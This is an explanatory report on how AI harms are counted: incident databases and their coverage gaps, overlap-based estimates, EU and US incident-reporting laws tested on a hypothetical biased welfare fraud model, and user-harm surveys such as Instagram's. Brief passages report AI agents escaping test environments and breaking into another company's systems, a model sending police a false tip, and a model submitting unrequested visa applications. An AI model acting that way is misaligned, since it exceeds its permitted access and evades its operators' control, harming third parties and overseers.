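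The study found 27,441 articles about the 470 events, but coverage was very uneven. The median event had 13 articles in English, while the most heavily covered had 2,405. In French, the median was zero. Some events had no articles in a given language, even though they were serious enough for a disaster or terrorism database to record them.

The number of deaths best predicted how much US outlets wrote about a disaster abroad, but the country's wealth also mattered. A disaster in Nigeria had to kill about ten times as many people as one in Russia to get the same amount of US coverage, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many. Earlier research on US television news between 1968 and 2002 found a 40-fold difference between Africa and Eastern Europe. Cai and colleagues found no significant reduction in coverage for African countries after accounting for national income and other factors,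 which suggests that poverty explains more of the gap than the continent does.

AI harms in poor countries probably face at least as large a disadvantage in getting foreign coverage as disasters there do, because most of these harms kill nobody, and deaths are the best predictor of foreign coverage of disasters. The comparison is imperfect because American journalists might be interested in a fault in an American company's product wherever it happens, in a way they would not be in a flood.

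Research on AI news has some of the same gaps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover AI risks, but it uses only articles in English, so it leaves out Hindi newspapers in India and Zulu newspapers in South Africa.

Harms outside the English-speaking world sometimes reach the databases. One entry concerns changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Such diffuse harms usually go unrecorded, but this one was presumably recorded partly because the victims were themselves news organisations.

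### Who appears, and who answers

Companies may never respond to the incidents recorded in a database. Richards and colleagues found recorded responses from developers or operators for only 48 of the 962 incidents they studied, or 5%. Editors did not start tagging responses until 2023, but the rate among incidents added since then was only slightly higher, at 5.8%. Some companies may have responded in ways that the submitted articles did not mention.

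Richards and colleagues found that victims did not get an answer more often when it was known whose system had harmed them. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action and new laws followed incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes. They also found tentative evidence that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. With only 48 cases, these patterns are suggestive at best.

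The number of incidents found for a particular group can depend heavily on the database. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so some of the OECD's incidents may also have been in the other two. For 112 of the incidents, the available reports had too little information to classify the harm to the individual child.

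None of these records includes a child's own account, and the adults who write about children tend to choose dramatic events. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. If a staff member had looked in the bag first, the detector would still have been wrong, but the error would probably not have made the news.

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia analyzed about 5,300 incident reports and found that harms vary with characteristics of the people harmed, such as age, race, gender and political identity (*Whose Risks Count?*). Such findings describe the harms that journalists and editors recorded. If reports about older people mostly concern scams, for example, that could be because scams harm them most or because reporters rarely ask how a benefits algorithm treats pensioners.

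Companies' own disclosures could in principle fill some of these gaps. In the US, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tested whether this requirement leads companies to disclose AI harms by comparing incidents with the filings of the companies involved. It found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. For half of them, neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned the type of risk involved. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

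Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but in only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power. The study suggests that filings cover a harm when it might cost the company money. No particular person has a legal claim over a harm spread across the public, as someone can after a crash.

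In one of the unmentioned cases, researchers found that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. None of the five companies listed unequal performance as a risk in its filings before the finding became public or in the months after.

As disclosure improved, the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, the filings still omitted 96% of the harms to public information, democracy and the distribution of power since 2024. The study could not assess 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company registered with the Commission. Because it started from incidents in the databases, it also could not test whether the filings covered harms that the press had missed.

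### Estimating what the databases miss

An analyst with two databases might try to estimate the number of unrecorded incidents from their overlap, as in the earlier example of the charity and the ombudsman. The general formula is

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

It assumes that the two lists are independent, but AI incident databases are not. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same sources. Both are likely to pick up a story that appears in dozens of newspapers and may miss one that appears only in a local paper.

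Suppose AI systems wrongly deny benefits in 2,000 separate incidents. National newspapers cover 100 of them, local papers cover 300, and nobody covers the rest. Two databases each pick up 90% of the national stories and 10% of the local ones, and within each type of story, their selections are independent.

| | National coverage | Local coverage | No coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
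| First database | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Second database | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| In both | 81 | 3 | 0 | 84 |

The formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 84, or about 171 incidents. Together, the two databases contain 156 different incidents, so the analyst would conclude that they had missed about 15, when they had actually missed 1,844.

She can correct part of the error by making separate estimates for national and local stories. The first is 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 and the second is 30 × 30 ÷ 3 = 300, for a total of 400, which is the correct number of incidents that at least one newspaper covered. The second estimate is fragile because it depends on only three shared incidents. If there had been two by chance, the estimate would have been 450, and with four it would have been 225.

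No refinement of this kind can recover the 1,600 incidents without coverage. They could not enter either database, so they don't affect the size of the lists or the overlap. If they included every incident that harmed speakers of a certain language, the formula for that group would be zero times zero divided by zero. The analyst would have no estimate and might easily mistake that for an absence of harm.

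Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If the analyst misses 21 of the 84 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 171 to 229. *Whose Risks Count?* instructed its language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule is sensible for building a collection, but it would make this estimate too high. A plausible estimate might therefore result from two errors that partly cancel out.

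A list from a different kind of source would help more than a third list from the news. The OECD plans to expand its monitor to include court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions. If it kept these sources separate, an analyst could check how many incidents in court records also appeared in the press.

### What the editors say they cannot know

Paeth and colleagues, several of whom edit the AI Incident Database, distinguish facts about incidents that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. For example, a company may know how many people its system affected but not publish the number. Such a fact becomes unattainable if nobody can find it out, because the system kept no adequate logs or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues point out that even compulsory reporting would not recover unattainable facts.

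Causes can be equally hard to establish, because an editor has to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. The Dutch scandal also has no definite start, since it is unclear exactly when the discriminatory part of the algorithm came into use, and no obvious end, since the damage to families continued after the accusations stopped.

Some harms appear only across a population. In one incident, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, but they think the effect on society could be serious. The database accepts such incidents, although they are among the hardest to analyse or compare. The postcode penalty from the start of this report could therefore qualify if somebody discovered it and published the evidence.

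Researchers have added more detailed labels to some entries. One scheme, which covered 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote, separates known facts about a failure from possible ones. Another, covering 214, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The people applying the second scheme sometimes disagreed, even after the instructions had been revised several times, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. If none of them shares the background of the people affected, they may overlook a harm that those people would recognise immediately.

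### The case for the databases

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of AI harm even if it counts some incidents twice, because so much harm goes unreported. This argument seems right for harms that people usually suffer in private, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits. It is weaker for rare events that attract heavy coverage. Newspapers probably report almost every fatal crash involving a driverless taxi, so duplicates could easily push the number of entries above the true total. Anyone who wants a lower bound has to remove the duplicates and remember that some entries are only allegations.

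A lower bound can be enough to justify action. A regulator who finds ten confirmed cases of a serious harm can open an investigation without knowing whether the total is 100 or 1,000. As with complaints, though, she cannot use the number of recorded cases to decide which group suffers most.

The articles can also include details that a count of incidents would leave out, such as how a system came to make a decision, what its operator did afterwards and how the victim tried to complain. The quality varies, and critics cited by Richards and colleagues say that media reports usually lack the technical information developers would need to avoid the same fault. In one exception, a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from a crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, but that researcher could also use official accident investigations, which most AI incidents never receive.

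The databases are perhaps most useful as a source of precedents. Entries include security robots that drove homeless people away and an eating-disorder helpline whose chatbot gave dieting advice. An official who receives a single strange complaint about a helpline can search for similar cases and learn that the complaint may not be a misunderstanding. A company about to launch a similar product will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

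Old news stories can become more informative alongside newer ones. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of a former California police officer who had used a network of number-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing. The same month, it added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used the same company's cameras to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported the Kansas case in October 2022, almost four years earlier.

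## Incident reports and complaints under AI laws

News-based databases miss any incident that no journalist hears about. A law can require the companies that build AI systems to report failures whether or not the press covers them. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws, and the US federal government began making its own arrangements in October 2026. Each reporting duty applies only to certain organisations and kinds of harm, and only once somebody knows that an incident has happened.

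### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act places most duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or have one developed, and fewer on "deployers", who use it. It is strictest about high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, lending and public benefits, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most powerful of the models behind products such as ChatGPT. The California and New York laws cover only "frontier" models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

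| Rule | Who must report | To whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authority of the country where the incident occurred | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure failures |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
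| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A new state office, DIGIT | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| White House statement, October 2026 | AI companies | Federal officials | Incidents involving their models | Immediately |

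Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, but not to routinely send the results to anyone.

The federal duty has the weakest legal basis. It comes from a statement by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It put a senior official at the Department of War in charge of designing the reporting process.

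Little of this information becomes public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure of incidents. California's emergency office will produce an annual summary from 2027, but without identifying details. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's AI Office must publish its decisions against companies that break the rules, but not the incident reports it receives. Outside researchers therefore cannot search these reports as they can search MAUDE.

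### A fraud model that selects migrants

Suppose a welfare agency in an EU country buys a model from a software company to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. The agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 10,000 are migrants. The model selects 2,000 people, including 600 migrants. It therefore selects 2% of all claimants but 6% of migrants. Nobody dies or falls seriously ill. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that this example is plausible.

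The software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The model is probably high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but not systems that profile people. This model profiles people, so it is not exempt even if the model only selects which files a caseworker will read.

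The company's duty under Article 73 depends on whether there has been a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) repeats the opening of the Act's definition in its draft guidance. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- (a) "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- (b) "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
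- (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- (d) "serious harm to property or the environment"

Only the fundamental-rights clause could apply here. The word "indirectly" helps the migrants, because the company can't avoid the duty just because a caseworker made the final decision. The draft guidance also treats discriminatory loan approvals as a fundamental-rights incident, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, and discriminatory fraud checks seem similar.

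However, selecting migrants three times as often is not automatically illegal. EU law bans ethnic discrimination in social protection, but the relevant directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality. It also allows a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The agency might argue that the model selects people with irregular incomes, who make more errors on their forms, and that many of them happen to be migrants. Unlike a death, this pattern therefore counts as an incident only after someone has formed a legal opinion about it.

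If it does count, the company must report it. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. The company may never see the claimants' files, and each caseworker sees only a few. The agency often has to record nationality or residence status to decide who qualifies for a benefit, so it could find the pattern by comparing its totals across those groups. But without that comparison, nobody becomes aware of the incident, and the time limit for reporting it never starts.

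Article 72 requires the company to monitor its product, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem because the company depends largely on data that the agency chooses to share. A new article in the 2026 regulation lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary. The article "does not create any obligation" to look, and it forbids passing the sensitive data to anyone else. An agency that relied on this permission could therefore check its own results but could not send claimants' ethnicity to the company, which has the duty to report.

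### The EU's moving deadlines

The 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow from that classification. The postponed duties include the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including those involving public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

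Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. So the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems took effect before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats both articles as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products. A company could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report about a benefits model until December 2027.

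If the agency already uses the model, the delay is longer. The Act will cover systems in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Later copies of an unchanged design are treated like the first. The company could therefore sell the model to ten more agencies, and all eleven could select migrants at three times the average rate until August 2030 without anyone having to report it under the Act.

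### The same model under the other rules

Article 55 doesn't cover an ordinary fraud model because it does only one job. If the software company had built its product on a large language model with systemic risk, that model's developer would have to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the developer would first have to hear about the migrants from the software company or the agency, and both may have missed the problem.

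If one company had made both the language model and the fraud product, it would report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office would then pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the claimants live.

An agency could use the same model without creating any duty under SB 53 in California or the RAISE Act in New York, because the model is far too small to count as frontier AI. Using a frontier model would make no difference, because an unjustified fraud investigation falls far below the laws' thresholds for harm. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mengesha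 and colleagues describe the RAISE Act's scope in similar terms.

Federal guidance excludes the fraud model for a different reason. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), three US agencies published voluntary practices in October that define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises its operator's controls. The fraud model does what the agency asks, so the 600 investigations of migrants would not count as an incident. Hoefer thinks the definition does fit an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website during testing, although the State Department processed none of them and nobody was harmed.

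The task force's broader statement covers incidents involving companies' models, but its focus so far has been security incidents such as breaches and hacks, so applying the statement to a biased fraud model would be a stretch.

### What a complainant has to know

The AI Act also gives people and organisations a right to complain that doesn't depend on the company. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI products. The complainant need not be a victim, so a migrants' charity could complain based on its clients' experiences. The authority must take complaints into account in its work but doesn't have to rule on each one.

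Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

To use either right, a claimant needs information that the agency may not have given her.

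| What she needs to know | Complaint (Article 85) | Explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI system was involved | Yes | At least a suspicion |
| Which organisation to approach | The right authority | The agency, which she knows |
| That a decision significantly affected her | No | Yes |
| Grounds to think that someone broke the Act | Yes | No |

Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list makes or helps make decisions about them. That duty has been postponed until December 2027, so until then a claimant may receive a letter that announces an investigation without mentioning the model. The agency could also argue that opening an investigation isn't yet a decision with significant effects.

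As with the missed cancers, the pattern is visible only across many cases, so even a full explanation of her case would not reveal it. She might learn that the model gave weight to her irregular income and recent change of address, and both details may be accurate. To detect the pattern, she would need to know how often the model selected other people, and Article 86 doesn't entitle her to that information.

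The long transition weakens these rights further. Until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to an existing system, its operators can hardly break them, so a complaint would have to allege one of the few practices that the Act bans outright. EU data protection law is a partial substitute, but its strongest rights cover decisions made without meaningful human judgement, and the agency can say that its caseworkers make the decisions.

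People also tend not to complain to regulators. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll about faulty products. Consumers who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. For a benefit claimant, the closest equivalent of the retailer is the agency investigating her.

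Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies, which enforce laws against discrimination, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must obtain them from the company or agency where necessary. An equality body could therefore investigate the fraud model without waiting for a claimant who understood it, but the body would still need a reason to suspect that model in particular.

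### The case for high thresholds

Some regulators are barely ready to receive reports. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 EU countries had fully designated the authorities that the AI Act requires, according to Forkast. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine industries including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, warn that low reporting thresholds can flood a system with reports of little use.

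In the fraud model example, if every investigation were reportable, the agency would send 2,000 reports, most about ordinary checks. An official reading them one at a time would probably not notice that 600 of them were about migrants.

Supporters of laws like SB 53 can add that catastrophes are different in kind because a country cannot undo fifty deaths, whereas it can correct a biased fraud model and compensate people afterwards. They can also argue that a law about catastrophic risk need not cover the fraud model because discrimination law already does. Wei and Heim lend this some support by noting that most reporting systems do not handle both safety and rights incidents, which may call for different responses.

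This seems to justify keeping the two kinds of report separate, but not leaving out reports on rights altogether. Discrimination law relies mostly on victims to bring cases, and the migrants don't know that they have one. The AI Act at least counts rights violations as serious incidents, which neither state law does.

### The case against them

Thresholds based on serious harm exclude most of the available evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. An organisation that examined only the major cases would miss many chances to fix a fault before it hurt someone.

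Companies can interpret vague thresholds in their own favour. When US rules didn't clearly specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for faults it had denied. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Providers can similarly evade the AI Act's fundamental-rights clause by denying any infringement until a court finds one.

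GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) focuses on how incidents come to light. In the preceding months, AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved, not from official reporting systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet their reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified EU authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

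A company that monitors its own models can still be slow to notice an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A short reporting deadline would not have helped during those two months.

GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and show that they had fixed the fault. These recommendations concern frontier AI, so they would not cover the fraud model, but the rule on preserving data would be worth adopting for it. If the agency kept a record of every score, an investigator could reconstruct the pattern even after the agency replaced the model.

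Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to defining a law's scope by the computing power or money spent on training. They mention an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available AI models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Such models could cause serious harm without meeting the definition of frontier AI. Matias and Zhang would instead judge a system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and the context in which people use it. Their main concern is AI agents. Of their three criteria, only context might cover the fraud model, which is small, has no tools and takes no action by itself.

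They also argue that everyone in the supply chain should report incidents. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download usually cannot see how people use it. If the welfare agency had built its system on a downloaded model, the original developer could not have known how many migrants the system selected. Only the agency or its contractors could have reported that.

### Getting organisations to report on themselves

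The organisation that knows most about an incident often has the most to lose by reporting it. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, and strong standards for disclosing and minimising conflicts of interest. They add that any resulting data will be unreliable because there are no agreed standards for AI incidents.

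GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies that report early and candidly. The White House task force has moved in this direction by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The difficulty, according to Hoefer, is that a frank report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to someone suing over the incident as it is for preventing the next one.

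Protection might persuade the agency to admit that its model was biased, but the migrants may need to use that admission to win compensation. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely both encourage learning and hold organisations accountable, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Protecting reporters also doesn't guarantee that organisations will take part. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

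Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations. This is a particular risk with public benefits, where the government that receives the report may also run the benefits agency. They recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because each group knows different things. The US system for pesticides does this, drawing on reports from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. For the fraud model, the equivalents might be caseworkers, advice charities, interpreters and the software company's own staff.

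Wider reporting would still depend on somebody noticing the pattern, but a duty to publish statistics on a fixed schedule, like the one on US mortgage lenders, would not. Each year, the welfare agency could report the number of investigations in each group: 600 among 10,000 migrants and 1,400 among 90,000 other claimants. Nobody would have to decide before publication whether the difference was illegal or counted as an incident.

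## Surveys of users and affected people

Yearly statistics could show that a welfare agency investigated 6% of its migrant claimants, but not how many of them fell behind on rent while the agency withheld their payments. Researchers could find that out by picking claimants at random from the agency's list and asking them. The survey would reach people who would never have complained, including those who did not know that they could. The researchers would also know how many people they asked, so they could calculate a rate.

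### Crimes the police never hear about

In the 1960s, US officials measured crime by counting what the police had recorded, so the figures could rise just because more victims called the police. A presidential commission paid researchers to survey households, and they found far more crime than the police had on file. Since the early 1970s, the government has run a national survey, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask people aged 12 and over in about 150,000 households a year what crimes they have experienced in the past six months and whether the police found out.

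In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2023*, victims said that the police had learned of about 45% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. Dai and colleagues had to make assumptions about this share, the report-to-incidence ratio, because it cannot be calculated from a database of complaints.

Crime survey interviewers mention places and kinds of events to jog people's memories, rather than just asking whether they have been the victim of a crime. They then record the details of each incident, and the Bureau later classifies the crime. A woman whose former husband pushed her down the stairs can therefore be counted as an assault victim even if she has never thought of it as assault. A survey on AI could similarly ask whether a benefit payment had stopped unexpectedly, instead of whether an AI system had harmed the respondent.

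### The Instagram survey

Instagram's algorithms choose which posts people see and which accounts to suggest to them. In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers surveyed a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Each person was asked about five of them. Instagram (2024) describes this survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, in slides that became public through a lawsuit. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened within the past week, had happened longer ago, or had never happened.

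Among users aged 13–15, 13% said they had received such advances in the past seven days. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, made the figure public. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Bejar (2023) says the research team first put it at 24.4% and later revised it.

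Two other early figures also look too high. Bejar told Meta's executives that 21.8% of this age group had been bullied in the past week and that 39.4% had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. In the slides, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been bullied, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves. The slides leave out users whose gender Instagram did not know, about a quarter of the whole sample. If these users made up the same share of young teenagers, their bullying rate would have had to be about four times that of the others to raise the average to 21.8%.

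Press accounts give different sizes for the survey. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses, while The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* printed "238,00", presumably meaning 238,000. The difference hardly affects the precision of the 13% figure. If 238,000 people each answered five of the 22 questions, roughly 54,000 would have answered the one about sexual advances. Only 67.5% of respondents reached the last question, which asked their age, leaving about 36,500. Even if only 5% of those were aged 13–15, there would be about 1,800 of them, and the margin of error would be around 1.5 percentage points.

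That margin accounts only for random sampling error. The survey could not reach teenagers who had already left Instagram, perhaps because of the advances. Its age categories also did not include children under 13, who are not supposed to have accounts but often do.

### How the published figures could be so low

Meta, which owns Instagram, publishes a measure it calls prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It estimated that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021.

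Content that makes up a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. If a teenager sees 2,000 posts and comments a week and 0.05% of them contain bullying, she will see one example a week on average. If the bullying is spread evenly at random, 63% of such teenagers will see at least one example in a given week (1 − 0.9995^2000).

Prevalence also leaves out much of what upsets people. In the survey, 68.6% of those who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week said it happened in private messages, and 93.8% said it came from someone they did not know. Moderators may also not recognise the problem from a single message. "Nice photo" seems harmless unless they know it is the thirtieth such message from the same adult. During Bejar's first period at the company, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break its rules. In half of the experiences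 that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders.

User reports captured even less. Bejar told the executives that 51% of respondents had had a bad experience in the past week, that 1% of those people had reported it, and that Instagram had removed the content after 2% of the reports. Out of 10,000 users, that would be 5,100 with a bad experience, 51 who reported one, and about one removal.

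The 1% understates how readily users report serious harm, because the 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash, which few people would report as abuse. But other research suggests that young people rarely report serious harm. A UCL-led study found that people aged 12–18 were unlikely to tell their school, their parents or the platform about non-consensual sexual images, according to *Young peoples' rates of reporting online harassment and abuse are 'shockingly low'* (2021).

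The design of a reporting form affects how many people complete it. When Facebook first gave 13- and 14-year-olds a set of questions for getting help with bullying, 11% of those who started it finished. After Bejar's team rewrote the questions with teenagers' help, 82% finished, even though the new version had more steps. An analyst counting reports could easily have mistaken the additional reports for an increase in bullying.

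### Meta's reply

Meta says that surveys and prevalence measure different things and that it uses both. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, stressed that another figure from the 2021 survey came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts (Rozen, 2026, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted*). Rappler reported that, after Bejar's Senate testimony, the company said it supported the surveys he had cited and had built tools to address potentially hurtful content. But Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition.

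Mosseri's objection to the wording has some merit. The question did not define an unwanted sexual advance, so one teenager might have counted a spam account offering nude pictures while another counted only messages from real people. Some of the 13% may also have been remembering something from two weeks earlier. But for the true figure to be close to zero, about one in eight of the teenagers would have had to over-report, which is hard to believe when they could have chosen "more than 7 days ago".

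A loosely worded question can also show change if researchers ask it repeatedly. Instagram planned to repeat its survey every six months and included a "holdout" group of users who had not received the latest safety changes. Both groups would presumably misunderstand a question equally often, so a difference between them is evidence that the changes worked. In 2021, users with the changes were less likely than the holdout group to have seen violent images that bothered them, but more likely to worry about what Instagram did with their data.

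### What Meta observed and what it did

The survey detected a harm that users could hardly report through Instagram's reporting system. As late as September 2023, Bejar and the teenagers he knew could not find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

Once Meta's researchers had the results, people inside the company could see the harm. Bejar emailed the results to its senior leaders on 5 October 2021. In his account, Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received such advances herself. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, never replied. From then on, the dispute is about whether Meta disregarded what it knew. *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) reports that Bejar repeated his account to a California jury in August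 2026, while Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its tools for protecting children. Meta settled with the states for $17 billion that month, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

Mosseri said in his deposition that Meta does not generally share survey results, so outsiders, including parents and regulators, did not learn of the 13% until Bejar went public in late 2023. Other results did not come out until February 2026, when Rozen reported that 19% of users aged 13–15 had told Meta in 2021 that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8% that they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

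In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, in a case about whether the company had accurately disclosed its platforms' risks. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Before the verdict, Meta said in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that recent lawsuits misrepresented its commitment to young people.

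### What surveys about AI ask

Most surveys about AI ask people how they use it or how they feel about it, and comparatively few ask whether it has harmed them. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, asked teenagers about AI companions in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), and the Pew Research Center asked them about chatbots in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) studied young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) surveyed US high schools for *Hand in Hand* (2025). In 2024, Consumer Reports asked adults about the use of AI in decisions such as lending. The survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that only 18% of UK residents knew about the use of AI in welfare, and it also asked about harm.

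| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Had used an AI companion | 72% | Use |
| Common Sense Media | Those who had used one | A companion had made them uncomfortable | About a third | Possible harm |
| Pew | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | Use |
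| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 US residents, 12–21 | Had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13% | Use |
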